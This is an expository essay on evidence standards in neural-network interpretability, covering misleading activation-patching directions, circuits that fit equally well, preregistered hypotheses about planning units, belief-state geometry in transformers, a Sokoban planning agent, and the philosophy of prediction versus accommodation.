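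Their simplest example is a network with three internal units that outputs whatever number it receives:

- Unit 1 copies the input, but the output ignores it.
- Unit 2 is always zero, but the output would add twice its value.
- Unit 3 copies the input, and the output adds its value.

An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally, using values from a run with an input of 5. The sum of these two units must rise from 1 to 5, so each rises by 2. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works even though unit 3, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. It works by combining unit 1's correlation with the input and unit 2's influence on the output, although neither unit has both properties in normal operation.

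Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John met for lunch, and John gave a present to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in one block of 3,072 units so that patching it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The block passes only 768 numbers to the rest of the network, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no influence on the output.

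Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that could not affect the output cut this reduction to 13.5%, and patching the entire block slightly strengthened the preference. A search could find a direction with a stronger effect even when the block's weights were replaced with random ones. The test sentences already used new names, objects and wording, so testing on held-out data did not expose the problem.

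The method also succeeded in the main channel that carries information between layers, where they found a direction that reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model favoured the wrong name. The effect was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant later components do not read.

Several researchers who had developed this method of finding directions responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard the results as facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test for illusions would reject genuine directions. In the three-unit network, removing the ineffective part of unit 3's direction leaves weights of (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with these raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

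That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction also gives an output of 5, so the three-unit network cannot show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about GPT-2. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so a component that shifts the preference by almost half is important. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A direction that shifts the output is useful for controlling a model even if the model never uses it. But the result with random weights is hard to dismiss if the claim is about how the model normally chooses a name.

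### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Directions are linear, but a network could also encode a variable nonlinearly. To allow for this, researchers can use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They write down an algorithm that might solve the task, then train the map so that particular coordinates stand for the algorithm's intermediate variables. To test the map, they replace a coordinate's value with its value from a run on another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

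Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, one can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce any output given the right activations.

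The result holds because an unlimited map can contain the algorithm even if the network does not. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's intermediate variable and store it in a coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate, the reverse map can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer.

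This also happened in practice, even in networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on choosing between two names. Their algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one. A flexible map matched this algorithm to randomly initialised models with 100% accuracy. When they restricted the map to linear functions, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly tracked how well the model did the task.

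Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find one that works on new inputs. Their maps did work on held-out sentences, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names therefore revealed the problem with the flexible maps, because a map that memorises fails on new vocabulary. The same kind of test had not detected the misleading direction in GPT-2, because an unused pathway can respond to any name.

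Restricting maps to linear functions mostly avoids this problem, but it assumes that the network encodes variables linearly, and there is evidence that some features are not linear. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because these track the model's performance more closely, but they admit that they cannot justify this preference formally. Linear maps sometimes outperformed the network itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues from the result that researchers should state which explanations a search allows, so that readers can recognise the restriction as an assumption.

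### Explanations that fit equally well

Even with perfect data and a short list of candidate explanations, more than one may fit. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations could in principle determine it uniquely. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which an explanation is not identifiable.

A network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*. To find the circuit, the part of the network responsible for this behaviour, researchers usually set every unit outside a proposed circuit to zero and check whether the output stays the same.

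| Proposed circuit | Output when *X* = 0 | Output when *X* = 1 | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | No |
| *A* only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| *B* only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Three circuits fit perfectly. Choosing the smallest leaves *A* and *B* tied, and because the two units are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help either, because it removes matches that chance could have produced, and all three of these are real and would remain with any number of inputs.

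Intervening on individual units can distinguish the candidate circuits. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly in both tests. The right interventions are obvious in this example, but in a large network researchers may not know which ones would distinguish the candidates.

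Researcher A could face the same difficulty with planning. One direction might represent the rhyme word the network has chosen, and another might represent that the prompt asks for a rhyme. If both perfectly match the labels on the current kind of prompt, A can't tell the two apart by writing thousands more prompts of that kind. A needs prompts on which they differ, such as a request to judge whether a finished couplet rhymes.

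In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations of their units as logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 possible locations.

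As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different units. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so unusually many sets of gates can reproduce its answers. A language model's behaviour on millions of texts constrains an explanation much more, but the model also has vastly more components that an explanation could use. Méloux and colleagues did not test language models, and argue that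 anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why.

Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that makes this possible. But a claim that a network plans is a claim about which process produces its behaviour. If two explanations fit equally well and only one includes a representation of the future word, the fit does not show whether the network plans. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers in this position report all the explanations that fit.

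### One circuit analysis, 15,840 ways

Researchers usually report one circuit, and the one they find may depend on how they search. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names. Mahale's motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such documents would be of little use if two competent analysts reached different conclusions about the same system.

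Mahale took seven kinds of choice from published software, including how to find the circuit, how to ablate the rest of the network and how to measure the result. Combining them gave 18,480 specifications, but one search method failed to run, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard. Mahale used a rule set in advance to turn each circuit into a claim about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

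Two specifications picked at random from the 7,561 give different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, at 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers, which contradicts the first. No single choice explained the disagreement, since 59.4% of pairs would still disagree even if every analyst used the same measure of success.

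Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from ten to 10,000 connections. Among discovered circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits are more stable than random ones and do contain information about the model. Across all sizes, discovered circuits disagreed more often than random ones (73.2% versus 67.7%), but this comparison is misleading because a large random circuit has connections to nearly every component and so always produces the same claim.

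For the same reason, the discovered circuits' advantage over random ones depends on circuit size. The advantage is clear for circuits of up to 200 connections, but between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits agreed with one another more often than the discovered ones did. The many circuits with only ten connections largely determine the average.

The 41.1% depends on which specifications Mahale included and which survived, so it is not the probability that the most common claim is true. One of the four measures of success rejected only 0.3% of its specifications while another rejected 77.9%, so the most lenient measure accounted for 52% of the final set. A choice that appears in published software may also be poor, and experts might agree more if they excluded the weakest choices. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models.

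*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both explanations were partly right, but that the first two studies' methods had made their results impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers can add replications, failed attempts and criticisms to existing papers, and where the community can use these to develop guidelines. They also want a record of the assumptions and experiments each claim depends on.

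Such a system would make it easier to see why two analyses disagree. But Lan and colleagues warn against treating guidelines as a checklist that certifies a result, since analysts can agree because they used the same procedure rather than because of how the network works. If every analyst of the two-unit example searched for the smallest circuit and broke ties alphabetically, they would all report *A* and leave out *B*.

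## Stating a representational hypothesis before looking

Researcher B named one unit before running any prompts, so B does not have to correct for 50,000 tests. But B has not yet said what result would count as evidence against the unit representing planning. If the unit scores *r* = 0.16, B can report a weak planning signal, and if it scores −0.16, B can suggest that planning suppresses the unit. If it scores zero, B can try another token or decide that the network represents planning in a direction instead of a single unit. B could defend any of these conclusions, and together they cover every possible result.

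B needs a representational hypothesis to rule some of them out. Such a hypothesis states what the network encodes, where and in what form, and what result would refute it.

### From a weak hypothesis to a strong one

Morcos and Leavitt show how to strengthen a hypothesis, using four successive versions of one claim about feature-selective neurons. These neurons respond mainly to one feature of the input, such as curves in a picture.

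Their "very weak" version is that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how a network functions. Nobody can say what a network would look like if these neurons were not its foundation, so no experiment can test the claim.

The "weak" version is that if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This could be false in principle, but a search will almost always find some. In the planning example, thousands of units pass an uncorrected test by chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve this problem, because even random networks contain units that respond reliably to particular words. Since the prediction comes true whether or not selectivity matters, its success is almost no evidence that it does. Morcos and Leavitt add that the prediction has no baseline and does not account for other reasons why selective neurons might exist.

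In the "average" version, selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, so ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. This is a causal prediction that an experiment can test. However, a drop in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, because training adjusts a network to the presence of all its units, so removing almost any of them is more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it.

The "strong" version predicts that ablating a neuron selective for curves will lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Morcos and Leavitt also state a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on selective directions than on selective neurons. If so, removing a direction should do more harm than removing single neurons.

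Even this version leaves open how close to proportional the drops have to be. The comparison also favours directions, because a single neuron is a special case of a direction, so the best direction is always at least as selective as the best neuron. A fairer test would compare neurons and directions of equal selectivity.

### What to fix in advance

"There are planning units" is a weak hypothesis. The table lists eight things B can specify to strengthen it, with one possible choice for each.

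| What to fix | "There are planning units" | B's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The function, defined by behaviour | Planning, in no particular sense | The model fits the start of a line to its ending: given lines without their last words, readers can tell which of two rhymes the prompt asked for in at least 65 of 100 cases |
| The variable encoded | Something related to planning | Whether the model has to choose a last word before it writes the line |
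| The location | Anywhere in the network | Unit 17,203, at the last token of the prompt |
| The form | Any unit that fits | A single unit with higher activation when the prompt requires planning |
| The inputs | Any prompts | 200 new prompts containing the word "rhyme": 100 ask for a line with a given rhyme, and 100 ask whether a finished couplet rhymes |
| The statistic and threshold | Whatever shows a difference | A correlation *r* of at least 0.20 |
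| The control | None | The unit in the same position in 100 networks with random weights |
| The result that would refute it | None | A score below 0.20, or a score at least as high in any of the random networks |

An unrelated unit has about a 1 in 450 chance of reaching a correlation of 0.20, while a unit with a true correlation of 0.25 reaches it about 77% of the time. B therefore has to accept about a 23% risk of rejecting a planning unit that strong. A failure would be evidence against this unit only, since the network might represent planning elsewhere.

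The behavioural definition comes first because the other choices depend on it. If readers cannot guess the rhyme from the rest of the line, B has no evidence that the model plans its lines, and a high score for the unit would need another explanation.

B's hypothesis can be broader than a single unit. It could cover a whole layer of 4,096 units if B raised the threshold to about 0.30 to account for searching that many. It could also cover a direction if B stated how to find it and kept separate prompts to test it. In each case, B needs to settle the range of options before seeing results that could influence the choice.

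Writing the hypothesis out also exposes weaknesses while B can still correct them. Both sets of prompts now contain the word "rhyme", but only one set asks the model to write verse, so a unit that responds to any request for writing would pass the test. B could add prompts that mention rhyme but ask for unrhymed lines.

### A shape calculated from the training data

B took the named unit from an earlier experiment. In a few cases a theory can supply the hypothesis instead, in much greater detail. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated a complicated geometric pattern and then found it in a network's activations.

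Hidden Markov models generated the training data. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens cannot be certain of the current state, but can keep a probability for each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

One of their models, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits its new state's own token with probability 0.6, or either of the other tokens with probability 0.2 each. After each token *x*, the observer updates the belief state η by Bayes' rule:

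η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾)

For each pair of states, the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting *x*. An observer who starts with no information gives each state a probability of one third. After the token A, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. A second A changes them to 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, but a B instead of the second A would change them to 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17.

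Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Its shape depends only on the process that generates the data, so researchers can calculate it without training a network.

The theory also gives a reason to expect this pattern in a network. To predict every token as well as possible, a network has to retain everything about the past that affects the future, and the belief state summarises exactly that. Shai and colleagues also hypothesised that the pattern would be linear, meaning that a weighted sum of activations would give each probability. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts one of their other processes perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so this hypothesis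 could have been false.

To test the hypothesis, they trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and recorded 64 activations in its final layer for every possible input. They then used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the activations. The predictions closely reproduced the fractal.

Regression can force data towards a desired shape, so the study included several controls. When the belief states were shuffled among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. When it was fitted to 20% of the inputs, it still reproduced the pattern on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training. Overfitting was unlikely anyway, because the regression has only 195 adjustable parameters and there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten tokens alone.

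The fractal is less surprising than it looks, however, because any network that predicts Mess3 well has to produce the same shape in its next-token probabilities, whether or not the theory of belief states is right about networks in general. In the version of Mess3 described above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of the first state, and the same holds for the other two tokens and states. The correct next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the fractal.

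Their second process is a better test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. After the first bit, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so two different belief states give the same prediction. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next token would not distinguish them. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of pairs of belief states. The true distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the measured distances, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

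Shai and colleagues had not specified in advance which layers would contain the pattern. In this second network, it was absent from every individual layer, including the last, and appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers. They explain that the theory requires the information to be somewhere in the network but does not specify where, and that the last layer can discard whatever is not needed to predict the next token. This is reasonable, but a hypothesis that the pattern would be in the final layer would have failed. They also set no limit in advance on how large the regression's error could be.

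*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) added networks with random weights, the control most needed in the original study. Random layers preserve a lot of information about recent tokens, so they might have produced the pattern too, but they fitted it poorly. In one experiment, the error of the fit was more than 80% lower in the trained network than in the random one.

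They also tested predictions of other shapes. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate their second process, but the equations for one qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, describe it compactly. Only the equations are quantum, and the networks ran on ordinary computers. For the second process, the theory predicts points in a disc instead of a triangle. The disc appeared in the activations, as did a curved shape predicted for a third process. The results were similar in four kinds of network.

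A theory that correctly predicts a different shape for each process has passed a much harder test than one that correctly predicts a single fractal. Riechers and colleagues also tested a rival hypothesis, that the networks approximate the process by keeping track of the last three tokens. Across pairs of inputs in the second and third processes, the predicted shapes accounted for at least 99% of the variation in the angles between belief states, and the rival for 36% to 56%. The rival was easy to beat because its belief states have many more dimensions, which makes them harder to fit. Riechers and colleagues also combined the activations of all layers from the start, so they didn't have to search for a layer, but their hypothesis didn't specify where in the network the shapes would be.

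In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained smaller transformers, with a single layer, on Mess3. They looked halfway through that layer, after the attention step, which combines information from different tokens. They found a fractal there, but not the one the theory had predicted from Bayes' rule. If the original prediction had been only that "a fractal" would appear, this result would have counted as a success.

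Piotrowski and colleagues explained the new fractal by revising the theory. Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, while attention adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token. The revised equations start from the belief of an observer who has seen no tokens and add an independent correction for each token. They match the observed pattern closely for some settings of Mess3 and less well for others. In the version described above, under the equations, a token's influence should shrink by a factor of 0.55 with each step back. The researchers had already seen roughly this decay when they adopted the equations, so the decay is weak evidence for the equations.

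If the process changes state often enough, the factor becomes negative, so a token's influence has to alternate between positive and negative. The weights in a single attention head cannot be negative, so the network should need a second head. Networks with one head did learn an incomplete pattern and predicted less well, and adding a second head corrected this.

Nobody knows the hidden process behind the text that large language models are trained on, so researchers can't calculate the pattern in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore looks for any simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in another number of dimensions), which is a much weaker prediction. The paper warns that several SAE features can span a simplex because each covers a different range of one variable, even if the network does not represent a mixture of possibilities. In that case, the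 best single feature would predict as well as the whole simplex. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) instead adds a hidden variable to realistic text, so that researchers have a known belief state to test for.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing agent

The rules of a task can suggest what a plan would have to contain, even though no equation gives the plan's form. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the rules of the puzzle Sokoban in this way in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, the player walks around an 8 × 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

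The agent is a neural network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updating them three times per move. Such agents solve more puzzles when researchers make them wait for a few moves at the start, which suggests that they use the time to plan, though there might be another reason.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose what to do. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends mostly on the squares next to it, so they expected the agent to store its plan square by square. They specified two concepts for each square:

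- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The hypothesis was that the 32 numbers for a square encode both concepts linearly.

This hypothesis is specific enough to test with very small probes, and a probe that reads one square has only 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so accuracy would be misleading. They instead used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged it over the five answers. A probe that always answered "never" would score just under 0.2. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board.

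| Concept | Squares the probe reads | F1 from the agent's three layers | F1 from the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's movement | 1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's movement | 3 × 3 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's movement | 1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box's movement | 3 × 3 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

Reading more squares improves probes on the raw board much more than probes on the agent's activity. This supports the claim about location, because it suggests that the agent already stores information about each square in that square's own 32 numbers.

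The raw board is a weak control, though. A probe applied to one square of the board receives only that square's contents, such as a wall or a box. The agent's layers combine neighbouring squares and would do so even with random weights, so an untrained copy of the network would be a closer comparison. A probe could also predict much of a game even if the agent didn't plan. If a box is next to a target, for example, an agent with simple habits will probably push it there.

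The results of the interventions are harder to explain if the agent has no plan. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's activations on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. If these activations hold the plan, the agent should then take the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

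| Layer | Agent takes the long route | With random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random weights often worked too, probably because an agent that leaves the short route has few other ways to finish the level. Without this control, the 56% in the first layer would look much more impressive than it is. The exact gaps are uncertain because the random results varied widely between the five sets of weights, and the 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations. But in the third layer, the gaps are about 70 percentage points or more for both concepts.

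The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues mostly show examples in which the decoded plan starts with an obvious route and then changes to a better one, and they don't specify a result that would count against this interpretation. Their separate behavioural experiment is more informative. It used levels in which pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks a corridor to another box. If the agent searches backwards from the far end, it should need to wait longer before its first move when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent didn't need to wait when the corridor had length 2, but needed to wait for three moves when it had length 14. The waits needed for intermediate lengths fell in between.

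The study left some choices open. Bush and colleagues tried probes of four sizes, all three layers and four alternative concepts, which makes 48 combinations. Trying several options hardly matters for the probes, because a search this small could not produce such large differences by chance, and the paper reports the alternatives. Choosing the concepts involved more judgement, and the paper gives no dates for these choices, so readers have to trust that the two main concepts came first.

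*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also tests the hypothesis that the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead from all the activations in a layer. These probes had 64 times as many weights as those for a single square, but did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. Bush and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis, but they showed only that a linear probe cannot read such a list. The agent could still encode one nonlinearly.

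Chess offers a more limited example. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested whether Leela, a strong chess network, represents moves that it has not yet made. The hypothesis specifies where to look, because each future move has a target square. Changing the activations at these squares had unusually large effects on Leela's choice of move. The study used puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without looking ahead. Such puzzles are suitable for testing whether look-ahead occurs at all, but they cannot show how often Leela uses it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this ability depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that other learned tendencies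 can override look-ahead, so Leela may represent the right continuation and still play a different move.

### When a stated hypothesis rules out too little

A hypothesis stated before an experiment can still rule out very little, most obviously because its wording is vague. "Foundation" has no agreed meaning, and "a fractal" would have fitted two different patterns in the same transformer. "The network represents planning" is also too vague, because it would fit a unit that detects requests for verse, a direction that encodes the next word, or a complete plan for the line.

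A precise hypothesis can still use the wrong concept. A person might write down a solution to Sokoban as a list of actions. If Bush and colleagues had tested only for such a list, they would have found almost nothing and might have wrongly concluded that the agent does not plan. A failed test counts against only one way of representing a function, so researchers need to try others before they conclude that the function is absent.

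The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a wrong concept can succeed if it resembles the right one. One alternative Bush and colleagues tested was the direction in which the agent will next leave a square, instead of the direction from which it will enter. Probes did only moderately worse on this, so if they had tested no other concept, the score would probably have looked like a success. Similarly, B's unit might encode how constrained the next line is, which usually goes together with having to plan it. To separate the two, B would need prompts that constrain the line without requiring a rhyme, such as requests to include five given words.

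Some tests would support almost any hypothesis. Morcos and Leavitt discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's decision. A map might highlight a cat's ears and so seem to confirm that the network recognises cats by their ears. But in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Since people also notice edges, the maps looked right whatever the network was doing. Alignment maps have the same defect if they are flexible enough to match any algorithm to a random network.

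Setting a numerical threshold in advance does not solve this problem if the test cannot fail. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds for explaining a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. He argues that a claim missing such a threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". One threshold required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing each component. His original prediction method produced correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks, so he replaced it with another, which scored above 0.9995.

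The new method predicts the effect by adding up small changes along the path from the altered activation to the normal one. Apart from rounding, this total has to equal the measured effect, because the two are the same quantity calculated in different ways. A second threshold was just as easy to pass for the same reason. A third compared the weights in the explanation with those in the network, and the difference was zero because McCann had built the explanation from the network's weights.

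McCann acknowledges all this and says that only the fourth test, which compared the explanation's outputs with the network's, was a real test. The explanation narrowly failed it, with an error 1.74 times the limit. He also applied the explanation to separately trained networks, where predictions could differ from measurements. The correlations between predicted and measured component effects were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the 0.99 threshold.

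## What advance commitment adds to the evidence

Researcher B registers the hypothesis that unit 17,203 responds to planning, runs the 200 prompts and gets a score of *r* = 0.30. Researcher A, who doesn't know about B's hypothesis, scans all 50,000 units with the same prompts and finds that unit 17,203 scores highest. Both researchers report the same unit, activations and *r*.

B's result, with a p-value of about one in 70,000, looks like strong evidence, while A's looks like what a scan of unrelated units would produce. But the network is the same whether a researcher names the unit before or after the test, so it is not obvious why the order should matter to a reader.

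### Why A and B should draw different conclusions

Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from. It multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true before the test by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a planning unit would have a true correlation of 0.25. On the scale of Fisher's transformation, a score of 0.30 lies 0.759 standard deviations from the value expected for such a unit and 4.344 from the value expected for an unrelated one. The likelihood ratio is therefore

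e^(−0.759²/2) / e^(−4.344²/2) ≈ 9,400

This number depends only on the score, so it is the same for A and B.

A and B start from different odds. Assume that exactly one of the 50,000 units carries information about planning. A had no reason to favour any of them, so the odds on unit 17,203 were 1 to 49,999 before the scan. Multiplying by 9,400 gives odds of 0.19 to 1, or a probability of about 16%. (Accounting for the lower scores of all the other units raises this to about 20%.) B chose the unit because of an earlier experiment. If the unit had a 10% chance of being the planning unit after that experiment, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9,400 gives odds of about 1,040 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%.

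B's advantage comes from the earlier experiment, not from committing in advance. If B had picked the number 17,203 at random, the probability would be about 16% for B too, even though the p-value would still be one in 70,000. If A read about the earlier experiment after finishing the scan, A should become as confident as B. The earlier evidence does not have to be strong, since a prior probability of 1 in 9,400 is enough for even odds after the test.

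The calculation behind A's 16% also assumes that a planning unit exists. If there is only a 50% chance that one does, the figure drops to about 9%. Both calculations compare a real correlation with no correlation, so they do not distinguish a planning unit from a unit that responds to any request for verse.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers call this puzzle the problem of prediction and accommodation. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if someone designed it to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without such design. Whether the data were known before the hypothesis matters only indirectly. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, but Einstein apparently did not build the theory to fit the anomaly, so many philosophers count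 the explanation as a prediction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only the ignorant. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis more credible. A mere guess gains no credibility from being made before the data are seen, as the example of the number drawn out of a hat shows.

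Many philosophers now think that prediction matters as a sign of something else, though they disagree about what. Patrick Maher imagined a person who predicts 100 coin tosses and gets the first 99 right. We would trust this person's prediction of the last toss, because the probability of 99 lucky guesses is 1 in 2⁹⁹ and a reliable method is far more likely. We would have no reason to trust a second person who watched the first 99 tosses, recited the results and then guessed the last one. Similarly, B's success is some evidence that B's earlier experiment is a good way to find planning units, which makes B's next choice more credible. A's success doesn't support A's scan in this way, because every scan has a top-ranked unit.

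Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, point to a different danger, that a hypothesis that fits a set of data too closely also fits the noise and will do worse on new data. They suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already seen, is defective only when it fails to guard against this. In their example, Penny forms a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data first. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's prediction gives it no extra support. But if we do not know what the theories are or how the two scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

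A reader of A's and B's reports knows the hypothesis but often doesn't know how the researcher reached it. If A reports the whole scan and applies the threshold for 50,000 tests, A has guarded against overfitting, and the score of 0.30 is below the required 0.34. If A reports only the unit and its score, the reader cannot make this correction.

However, a safeguard against overfitting has to account for how many candidates were searched. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Adding unit 17,203 to a model that otherwise ignores the activations raises the logarithm by 9.4 and adds one parameter, so the model with the unit scores 8.4 higher. But the criterion includes no penalty for choosing that unit from among 50,000. Such a penalty would be about ln 50,000,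 or 10.8, which is more than the 9.4 improvement.

John Worrall gives the most precise account of what A's data do support. He observes that scientists often use data to fix a value that a general theory leaves open. The data then support the specific version of the theory only for someone who already accepts the general one. For instance, scientists who accept that light is a wave can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from interference patterns, but the patterns they use for this are not by themselves evidence that light is a wave. A's general theory is that some unit carries planning, and the data are used to fix which unit it is. If there is a planning unit, the scan identifies unit 17,203 as the best candidate. But every scan produces a best candidate, so finding one is little reason to think that a planning unit exists.

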